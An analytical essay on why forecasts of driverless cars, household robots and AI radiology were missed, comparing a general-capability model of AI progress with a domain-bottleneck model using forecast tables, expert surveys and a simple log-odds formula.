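# Missed forecasts for self-driving cars, household robots and AI radiology, and what they imply for predictions from general AI progress

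## The three predictions and the two models of progress

Since the early 2010s, prominent engineers, executives and scientists have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon drive cars anywhere, do the housework and replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The deadlines have passed, and people still do most of that work. Over the same period, AI became very good at things most people find much harder than housework. It now proves famous theorems and writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Yet *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robots for the research organisation Epoch AI, found no machine that had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. Hospitals are also short of radiologists.

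Forecasters often reason, roughly, that AI is improving fast overall, so it will soon be able to drive, practice medicine and do housework. This is a natural expectation, because a person who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always load a dishwasher. Whether the inference is sound for machines depends on what links progress in one kind of work to progress in another. The three old predictions are useful evidence because enough time has passed to check them.

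### The three cases

The forecast for driving was that cars would soon carry people anywhere with nobody at the wheel. In late 2026, driverless cars carry people in some places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had brought its driverless taxis to 14 US cities by September. Since October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa can hail one with the company's app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Each service is still limited to a set area. Engineers call the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a self-driving system is meant to work its "operational design domain", and the forecast was for a much larger domain than 14 cities.

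In radiology, the forecasters reasoned that software able to spot a tumour as well as a doctor would soon make the doctor unnecessary. In late 2026, hospitals have too few radiologists, and software has only begun to read some kinds of image on its own. Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, describes growing volumes of scans and a continuing shortage of people to read them. The market-data firm MedScout found that hospitals buy AI to get through more work, not to replace their readers, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Siddiqui's article is an opinion piece and MedScout's is a company's own market report, so neither is an official count of the workforce, but both suggest that hospitals still need radiologists.

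The third forecast was that a machine would do the chores in an ordinary home. The company 1X now sells a humanoid household robot called NEO for about $20,000. Dolejš (2026) reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that NEO does only basic chores by itself, and that for everything else a person controls it remotely by arrangement with the owner. Roboticists call this teleoperation.

### Two models of progress

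All three are lagging domains, meaning fields in which AI performs much worse, relative to people, than it does in its strongest fields. There are two broad ways to think about how such a field catches up.

In the **general-factor model**, one underlying level of AI capability drives progress in most domains, and the lagging ones follow the general trend. Physical fitness works somewhat like this. Someone who takes up running finds stairs, cycling and football easier after a few months, even without practising them.

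Evidence supports the model. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems, and a system that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on the others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that Epoch AI relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability. Its main measurements cover software work, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that follow-up research in other domains found similar exponential growth, starting from different levels.

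That last qualification is important because METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. AI can improve at the same rate in two fields and still be years behind in one of them. A correlation among benchmarks also covers only the kinds of work that someone has turned into a benchmark, which have mostly been tasks on a computer. Epoch AI itself raises the concern that developers may concentrate on fields such as coding and neglect many others that matter a great deal to the economy.

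On the **domain-bottleneck model**, a domain advances only as people remove its own obstacles, such as missing data, inadequate hardware, poor reliability and restrictive rules. Similarly, a very fit runner who has never been in the water cannot swim, and more running will not teach them how.

Each of the three fields has candidates for such an obstacle. For household robots, one is generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, ranks this above agility and dexterity as the biggest challenge in robotics, since every home is different and keeps different things in different places. In radiology, MedScout says the spread of an imaging tool depends on whether anyone reimburses the hospital for using it, not on how well the software performs, and reimbursement does not change because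 AI gets better at proving theorems.

The weakness of the domain-bottleneck model is that people can name the wrong bottleneck. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with a roboticist who designed a set of everyday tasks to be beyond current robots. He thought that turning a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Within months, robots beat the test using only cameras, after engineers gave them more demonstrations to learn from, so the bottleneck for those tasks turned out to be data rather than hardware.

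Forecasters would track different evidence under the two models. Someone who holds the general-factor model can follow an overall index of AI capability and estimate how far a field such as housework lags behind it. Someone who believes in bottlenecks will learn little from that index and will instead look at how much robot training data exists, how well robot hands work, or what regulators and insurers permit.

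Most people who think about the question probably hold some mixture of the two models. The runner who starts practising in a pool may learn to swim sooner than an unfit beginner would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar when it tested general-purpose AI models on robot arms. In some of these tests, a specialised control model turned camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, while a general-purpose model supervised it. Newer general models more often recognised when a proposed movement was going to fail, so some general progress did carry over. But overall the arm still did slightly worse with a supervisor than without one, and the strongest general models gave a net benefit only on tasks that the specialised model could not do alone.

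Rivière and Denain describe a similar mix in how companies build robots. The leading developers now start from a robot foundation model, a control model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Some of these build directly on models trained on ordinary images and text, so they benefit partly from general AI progress. But for the harder tasks, engineers still have to collect data on the task itself.

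### Embodied and safety-critical work

Why should these fields in particular lag? Two properties set them apart from mathematics and programming.

The first is that much of the work is embodied, meaning that a machine has to sense and act in the physical world. A program that fails a test can run again a second later at almost no cost. Physical trials are slower and can do lasting damage, such as a broken glass, and someone has to put the room back in order between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

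Some embodied work is easier than the rest, though. Rivière and Denain found that robots which only need to get from one place to another are already in commercial use, while most of those that must handle objects remain in the laboratory. They attribute this to the fact that moving around tolerates larger errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The setting also matters. A warehouse company can arrange the building around its robots and keep it that way, which is one reason robots that pick items from shelves work reliably there. A home is harder because it keeps changing, as when a family buys new pans or moves the furniture.

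The second property is that a single error can injure or kill, so a system is of little use until its failures are very rare. The usual measures of AI progress are less informative here. METR's best-known figure is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but a taxi must be far more reliable than that. METR also publishes figures for 80% success, but not for 99%, because this would take many more test tasks and the results would be far more sensitive to a few faulty ones. Since the trends at 50% and 80% look alike, METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That may well be right for software, but it is a long extrapolation for driving, where even 99% would be far too low.

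Driving fully has both properties. Housework is plainly embodied, but its danger varies by chore. Folding a towel badly hurts nobody, while cooking involves heat and knives and leaves little time to correct a mistake.

Radiology belongs with self-driving cars and household robots for two reasons, even though radiologists do much of their work at a screen and the software that assists them does not control a vehicle or robot. First, errors harm patients, because a missed tumour goes untreated and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Second, the images come from machines scanning physical bodies. Scanners differ between manufacturers, staff set them up differently, and patients breathe, move and carry metal implants. Software trained on one hospital's images may therefore be given rather different ones at another hospital in the same city. Researchers call such a difference between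 training data and the data encountered in use a distribution shift.

Including radiology also makes for a better test. The forecast for it failed even though radiology doesn't require dexterous hands or long-lasting batteries, so the limits of robot hardware can't explain the whole delay.

### Doing the task, using the system, replacing the people

Arguments about these forecasts often conflate three claims. The **capability** claim is that a system can do the task under test. The **deployment** claim is that people regularly use the system for real work. The **replacement** claim is that the people who used to do the work no longer do it. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next.

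A system can be capable of a task for some time without being deployed. The robot company Figure released an uncut hour-long video of a humanoid sorting parcels on a conveyor belt. Rivière and Denain judged the performance good enough to consider for real use, but at the time they knew of no warehouse that was using it. Capability is also a matter of degree. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure later tested its robots in 30 homes they had never entered, and that they completed a little over half of the trials. This is a considerable achievement for robots that start with no data from the home, but a household that wants its beds made every morning would find them unreliable.

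A product can also be in use before AI can do its job unaided. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics has offered a humanoid housekeeper for $30 an hour. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that one customer thought it did a solid job, but a human operator was controlling it remotely. The visit is therefore very weak evidence of what AI can do by itself, and the same caution applies to any video of a robot at work that leaves out who or what was controlling it.

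AI is normally deployed in radiology without replacing radiologists. Software that flags possible abnormalities has been in regular use for years, and it does not always save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each finding is real.

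Even very capable software may not eliminate a job, because a job involves more than completing a series of tests. METR warns against reading its results as a forecast of automation. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people and aims that are hard to score. The human experts it uses for comparison also start each task like new hires, without the context an experienced employee would have.

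A Waymo taxi has no human driver, so replacement is complete for that journey, but it has barely started for driving as an occupation. A person may also still be monitoring the fleet remotely.

A forecast can therefore be right about one claim and wrong about another, which affects how much a miss counts against either model. Benchmarks and time horizons measure capability. Suppose a system passed its tests on schedule but hospitals kept all their radiologists. A defender of the general-factor model can fairly reply that the model was only ever about what AI can do. But the defender then concedes that payment rules, liability and the rest of the radiologist's job decide when anything changes for patients or doctors. Those are the obstacles that forecasters should study under the domain-bottleneck model.

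## What was predicted, and how each forecast turned out

Most of the famous forecasts date from 2015 to 2017, when neural networks had recently become good at recognising what was in a photograph and car companies were competing to announce a driverless car. The table lists these forecasts by date, along with a few older ones and two later ones from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla.

| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
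|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates, Microsoft | January 2007 | Robotic devices will become a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life | None | Robot vacuum cleaners became common, but robots that do general housework did not |
| South Korean government, as Gates reported | January 2007 | A robot in every home | 2013 | Missed |
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Partly met: passengers rode in 2017, with an employee at the wheel |
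| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | January 2016 | Owners will summon a car from across the country | Early 2018 | Missed |
| AI researchers (survey median) | Mid-2016 | Even odds that a robot can fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| AI researchers (survey median) | Mid-2016 | Even odds that machines can do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not yet due |
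| Baidu | June 2016 | Mass production of driverless cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing, with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Elon Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
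| Geoffrey Hinton | Late 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Missed as a claim about radiologists; partly right about reading images |
| General Motors (GM) | November 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Missed; a small service opened in 2022 and closed in 2023 |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
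| Elon Musk | July 2025 | Driverless rides for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |

### Driving

Brin, a co-founder of Google, made the mildest of the driving forecasts. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google, Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience such cars. By then, Google's test cars had driven about 300,000 miles with trained staff at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of that project, began offering rides to residents of Phoenix in April 2017, with an employee in the driver's seat. In October 2020, it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public there. Brin was right if he only meant riding in the cars, but about three years too early if he meant cars with no driver.

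Like many early forecasts, Brin's started from a demonstration. The reasoning was that if a machine can already do something, it only has to do it more reliably, and engineers are good at improving things that work. Musk made this argument openly in December 2015, when he told Fortune that Tesla had all the pieces and just needed to refine them and make sure they worked in a huge number of environments. He thought that would take about two years.

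A system can complete a demonstration successfully and still fail very often. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles on average. It will still complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about nine times out of ten. A commuter who drives it 13,000 miles a year would meet a serious mistake two or three times a week.

Companies also choose which drives to show. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself from a house to the company's headquarters, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2023 Reuters reported testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, that the company had mapped the route beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film it parking itself.

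According to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*, which draws on a reader's notes, Musk wrote in January 2016 that within two years owners would be able to summon a car from across the country, and that it would charge itself along the way. Later that year he promised a drive from coast to coast by the end of 2017. Such a trip appears to have happened about nine years after the promise, with people charging the car.

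In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, a figure based on the size of its fleet. Tesla believed the cars it was already selling had all the sensors and computing power they needed, so a software update could turn them into taxis overnight. Customers' cars could also help Tesla develop that software by sending back footage of unusual situations to train its neural networks.

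Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so the part of the forecast based on factory output was reasonable. But the number of cars doesn't show when the software will be good enough to drive them. More footage can fix only some of the software's failures, and Musk had no measurement of how many of those were left. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reports that Tesla's first taxi service opened in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

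Ford's and GM's dates look more like production schedules. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service in 2021. That allowed five years, roughly what a carmaker needs to develop a new model. GM told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a large driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019. Both companies knew how to plan the development of a vehicle, but nobody had finished self-driving software before, so they had no past project on which to base an estimate.

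GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch of its robotaxi service in July 2019 and opened it to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded it a year later, as Brooks recounts. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

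GM also expected hardware to become much cheaper. In October 2017, Cruise bought a maker of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and said the firm's design would cut the cost of each sensor by 99%. Cheaper sensors would make a working taxi more profitable without solving the safety problems of an unreliable one.

In his essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*, Lyft co-founder Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides across the country within five years. They would take the easy trips at first, and human drivers would do the rest. This was a sensible way to start, but it didn't explain why driverless rides would outnumber the others by 2021. For that to happen, the cars would have to work in most of the places where Lyft operated, and somebody would have to pay for an enormous fleet.

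Baidu, the Chinese search company, likewise said in 2016 that it would mass-produce driverless cars within five years. In 2021 it was still running only small services. In August 2022 it received permission to charge for rides with no staff in the car, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that major executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late.

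### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In late 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Hinton made a prediction about accuracy and gave advice about training radiologists, and the two should be assessed separately. He based the prediction on the reasoning that a neural network could train on scans from many hospitals, and so get much more experience than a radiologist can in a career.

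Hinton also had good grounds for expecting fast progress with images. In 2012 he and two of his students entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their network left the right answer out of its five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best entry had an error rate below 4%, while a researcher who tried the task himself had an error rate of about 5%. Since neural networks had overtaken a person on photographs in three years, five years for X-rays seemed plausible.

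The prediction was partly right on a narrow reading. By 2021 software had matched specialists in some studies of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms. But a radiologist has to notice thousands of possible abnormalities across many kinds of scan, and no system could do all of that in 2021. The ten years in Hinton's more cautious forecast have now passed as well.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists depended on much more than the software's capability. Reading images would have to be nearly the whole job, hospitals would have to adopt the software quickly, and the number of scans could not grow too much. Hinton did not argue for these steps between capability and replacement.

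The timing also made the advice risky. In the United States, a doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2021. That would have been fine if software could do the whole job by then. If it took ten years, as Hinton allowed, patients would have faced five years of a shrinking workforce with no software ready to take over. Hospitals kept training radiologists and are still short of them.

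In a May 2025 email to The New York Times, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists to work with AI, which would make them more efficient and accurate.

This concession fits the evidence better than the original statement, but it mostly makes the prediction about accuracy easier to defend. If Hinton was talking only about image analysis, he gave little reason to stop training radiologists, who also do the rest of the work.

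### Household robots

In *A Robot in Every Home*, an essay in the January 2007 issue of Scientific American, Gates compared robotics to the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s, when hobbyists were building machines that few people could yet use. He thought robots would eventually become as ordinary as computers had. He gave no date for this, so his forecast had no deadline to miss, but he mentioned a South Korean ministry's hope of putting a robot in every home by 2013.

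Gates argued mainly that robot parts were becoming cheap. Processing power that had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 cost pennies by then, and sensors and motors were also getting cheaper. This was a sound reason to expect affordable robots. The prediction held for robot vacuum cleaners, which only have to move around a floor, and one company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

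The price of parts is a much poorer guide to when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher. Falling prices brought in more buyers for early personal computers because the machines could already do real work, but a household robot that can't do the chores is not much use at any price. A cheaper NEO would still need its remote operator for most chores.

Folding laundry is one chore that seemed close to being automated. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, successfully folded previously unseen towels in all 50 trials, though it took about 25 minutes per towel. An optimist could reasonably have thought that the hard part was over and that faster computers would make the robot fast enough. The surveys below show that AI researchers expected this chore to be automated early.

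### Which forecasts people remember

The table is a biased sample of what people expected, because a forecast tends to become famous when it is bold, comes from someone well known and turns out to be wrong. Few people remember an engineer who said in 2016 that driverless taxis would arrive slowly, one city at a time.

People also don't often mention forecasts that were too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars were driving on Californian roads. Modest promises that companies keep also get little attention. Waymo, for example, added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would.

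We can't work out from the famous forecasts how often people were wrong, because nobody knows how many forecasts there were in total. Even Brooks's list of 20, which is more systematic than most, contains only forecasts he chose to collect.

Many of the forecasters also had something to sell. Tesla began charging customers for an option called Full Self-Driving in October 2016, long before the cars could drive themselves. Brooks argues that many buyers paid for the software because they expected their cars to soon earn money as taxis. Lyft had taken $500 million from GM earlier that year. Microsoft had just released programming tools for robots when Gates's essay appeared. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money and hire engineers long before anyone can check the prediction.

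This is a good reason to give executives' dates less weight, but it doesn't explain every miss. Hinton was not promoting a radiology product of his own. Researchers had little reason to exaggerate in confidential surveys, yet they still expected laundry folding too soon. People can draw the same wrong conclusion from a demonstration whether or not they profit from it.

A better test would use forecasts written down in advance and kept whether they were right or wrong. The surveys of AI researchers and Brooks's own predictions come close to this.

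### What AI researchers expected

In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks and a few whole jobs (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Scott Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that these 352 experts were the only people who predicted the AI revolution.

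Grace and colleagues defined the laundry task as folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median estimate was an even chance of AI doing this within 5.6 years, or by early 2022. For truck driving, the median date was 2027.

Each date marks an even chance, so the researchers expected about half of such milestones to come later, and one late milestone proves little. Only 30 people answered the question about laundry. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For some tasks this makes a miss hard to establish, because perhaps nobody tried. Lack of effort is a weak explanation for laundry, which several well-funded robot companies have worked on. As late as January 2026, Brooks described the grasping in humanoid companies' videos as painfully slow.

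The researchers were much more cautious than the executives about driving, but not at all cautious about laundry. Musk predicted complete autonomy by 2017 and a million robotaxis by 2020, while the surveyed researchers gave only a 50% chance of automating truck driving by 2027.

The researchers expected AI to take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 43.4 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. AI has since done both, several decades early. The researchers got the order of advances wrong, because they expected robots to fold shirts long before AI could do original mathematics. Their error was therefore not just too much optimism about AI, and moving all their dates by the same number of years would not have corrected it.

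The same pattern was still visible in the autumn of 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave better than even odds that laundry folding would be feasible within ten years, and expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17. They expected AI to need 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. AI has already begun to solve some long-standing problems, the category expected to take longest.

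Researchers had nevertheless changed their minds about some physical work. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the later surveys with the one from 2016. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier one for AI researchers. Yet between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2047.

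The wording of the questions also made a large difference. In 2023, researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would be able to do every task, but 2116 for every occupation, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they suggest that people may think of physical work when they picture an occupation and not when they picture a task. If so, even experts can give an early date for AI in general without having thought much about physical work.

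The form of the question also matters. Some respondents named the year by which they thought machines had an even chance of being able to do every task, and their answers came to 17 years from the survey. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. A difference this large makes it unwise to treat a survey median as accurate to within a few years.

### Brooks's dated predictions

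Rodney Brooks spent decades building robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in several companies. On 1 January 2018, when optimism about driverless cars was still high, he published a long list of predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050.

He considered separately how fast researchers have new ideas, how fast excitement spreads, how fast companies deploy a technology at scale, and how fast the economy changes as a result. In his view, people go wrong by assuming that these all happen at the same speed. A forecaster who sees a good demonstration and expects a national taxi service soon afterwards makes this mistake.

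Rodney Brooks gives each prediction one of three labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. When a prediction's date arrives, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing its original wording.

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. He had said that the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and there still isn't one. He also expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but now thinks that prediction is at serious risk of being wrong.

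Brooks was similarly cautious about robots. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He expected a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that he had seen no demonstration of the home robot. He also marked the elderly-care prediction as correct ahead of time, because no robot could yet do even one of the tasks dependably.

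Brooks may have been much too pessimistic in one case. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major US city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo now has a service that looks and feels like this in San Francisco, eight years early. He classes the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely when they get stuck, and in 2018 everyone was promising cars that needed no such help.

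This objection is partly fair, since he is holding the companies to what they promised, but he has not applied the standard consistently. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. When he reviewed that prediction in mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote helpers and still thought he would be right. If he also counted them for the 2032 prediction, that prediction would be a clear miss. He has a commercial interest in the distinction too, as his company Robust AI sells warehouse robots that work without remote operators, and he contrasts them with Waymo's cars.

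Brooks's score also benefits from the form of his predictions. Most of them give a "no earlier than" date, so they fail only if something happens sooner than he expected. His prediction that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 counts as correct, even though the share was below 8.5% in 2025 and he admits that he was far too optimistic. The executives predicted that things would happen by a certain date, so their forecasts fail if something happens late. Because most of these technologies ran late, Brooks's format was bound to do better than theirs. His score is therefore good evidence that progress was slower than the executives claimed, but weaker evidence that he could tell when a given technology would arrive.

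## How a forecast from general AI progress reaches a lagging domain

Brooks, the executives and the surveyed researchers mostly chose their dates by judgement. Someone who accepts the general-factor model can instead calculate a date from the trend in overall AI capability and two numbers that describe the domain. Writing out the calculation shows which inputs anyone has measured.

### The general-factor model as a formula

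Success rates are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%. A robot that improves from 50% to 70% in one year can't keep gaining 20 points a year. Statisticians avoid this problem by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are about 4.6. Log-odds can rise without limit as the success rate approaches 100%.

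Under the general-factor model, a system's chance of success in a domain d follows this formula:

> log-odds of success in d = a_d(θ − b_d)

Here θ is the system's general capability, which is the same in every domain. The domain's difficulty, b_d, is the value of θ at which a system succeeds half the time. The parameter a_d measures how strongly the domain responds to general capability. If a_d is large, a modest rise in θ turns rare success into routine success, but if a_d is zero, no rise in θ changes the success rate.

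Exam designers use an equation to estimate, from marked papers, how able the candidates were and how hard each question was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same equation to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions, and Epoch AI's index of general capability uses this method. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe each model's capability with a single number, mainly for simplicity, though they accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do.

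To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know how fast θ is rising. If it rises by g units a year, then:

> years from 50% success to a required success rate = log-odds of the required rate ÷ (a_d × g)

A system that is still below 50% first needs (b_d − θ) ÷ g years to reach it. The table shows the additional years needed after that if θ rises by one unit a year.

| Required success rate | Failures allowed | Years after 50%, if a_d = 1 | Years after 50%, if a_d = 0.5 |
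|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 27.6 |

Halving a_d doubles every wait. Even with a_d at 1, each tenfold cut in failures takes about 2.3 years. At that rate, a towel-folding robot that needs to succeed 99% of the time could be in use nine years before a machine that may fail only once in a million attempts, even if both reached 50% on the same day.

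A higher b_d delays a domain by the same amount at every level of reliability. If housework is five units harder than programming, and θ rises by one unit a year, household robots will reach each level five years after programming systems do. A lower a_d makes the delay grow as the required reliability rises. Someone who expects robots to stay "a few years behind" chatbots is assuming that only b_d differs.

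A forecaster can estimate a_d × g directly from a domain's record, but small errors in early test results can move the forecast date by years. Suppose robots complete a chore 10% of the time in one year and 50% of the time two years later. Their log-odds have risen by 2.2, or 1.1 a year, so they should reach 99% in a little over four more years. If the true figure in the first year was 20%, they would need more than six and a half years.

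The estimate is even less reliable when success is very rare. Ho and colleagues warn that on the newest and hardest benchmarks, most models score so low that the difficulty estimates are very uncertain and probably too high. Lagging domains often have the same problem. When every robot fails at a chore, we can't tell from the scores how many years away success is.

Benchmarks are little help at the other extreme either. Many contain mistakes that keep even a perfect system's score below 100%, so they can't show whether the curve still holds at one failure in a million. The bottom row of the table extrapolates far beyond any benchmark score.

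### Adding the domain's own obstacles

The domain-bottleneck model needs one more term:

> log-odds of success in d = a_d(θ − b_d) + s_d

The new term, s_d, rises only with work on the domain itself, such as collecting robot demonstrations or testing a car on more roads. People who believe in bottlenecks think that a_d is small in the lagging domains and that most progress there comes from s_d.

Suppose a_d is only 0.2, and work within the domain raises s_d by 0.8 a year. With θ rising by one unit a year, the log-odds still rise by one unit a year, and the system goes from 50% to 99% in 4.6 years. If the money for robot data ran out when the system reached 50%, general progress alone would take 23 years to get it to 99%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about a domain's past, and even about the likely date, but disagree about what would happen if the robot companies closed.

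Adding the terms together is a mild version of the bottleneck model, because enough general capability can still make up for a missing requirement. Sometimes it can't, as when a robot's hand is unable to grip a wet glass and drops it however well the robot plans. In a stricter version, the weakest requirement sets the limit, and general progress has no effect until engineers fix that requirement. A domain could then stall for years and improve suddenly once they do.

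The two models also overlap if general AI helps people do the domain's work, for example by writing the software for robot simulations. A faster rise in θ would then make s_d rise faster.

Within a single domain, θ and s_d have usually both risen over time, so a smooth upward trend fits either model. A better test is a period when general progress changed speed. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024, at 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35 before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a second speed-up, this time in Anthropic's models on an index of benchmark scores. If θ rises 1.9 times as fast, the general-factor model predicts that going from 50% to 99% will take 2.4 years instead of 4.6, with the same proportional cut in every domain. Under the bottleneck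 model, progress in driving and housework would hardly speed up.

Such a test depends on measuring the speed-up correctly, which is difficult. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations often gave false positives on simulated data. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on the capability index, as they do for IQ, and that the apparent acceleration of 2024 may come from how people measure AI. This objection matters more for comparing the speed of θ in two periods than for estimating a_d × g, because a domain's own success rates don't depend on the units of θ.

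### Evidence that benchmarks share a common factor

The general-factor model makes sense only if something like θ exists. For computer-based work, there is good evidence that one number captures most of the differences between AI models.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

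Ho and colleagues gave each of 179 models a single capability number, using scores from 38 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with the most data, these numbers accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. To test whether capability also predicted METR's time horizons, they fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models. The line accounted for 85% of the variation among the rest. By extending the trend in capability to October 2028, they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with a range of roughly 3 to 30 weeks.

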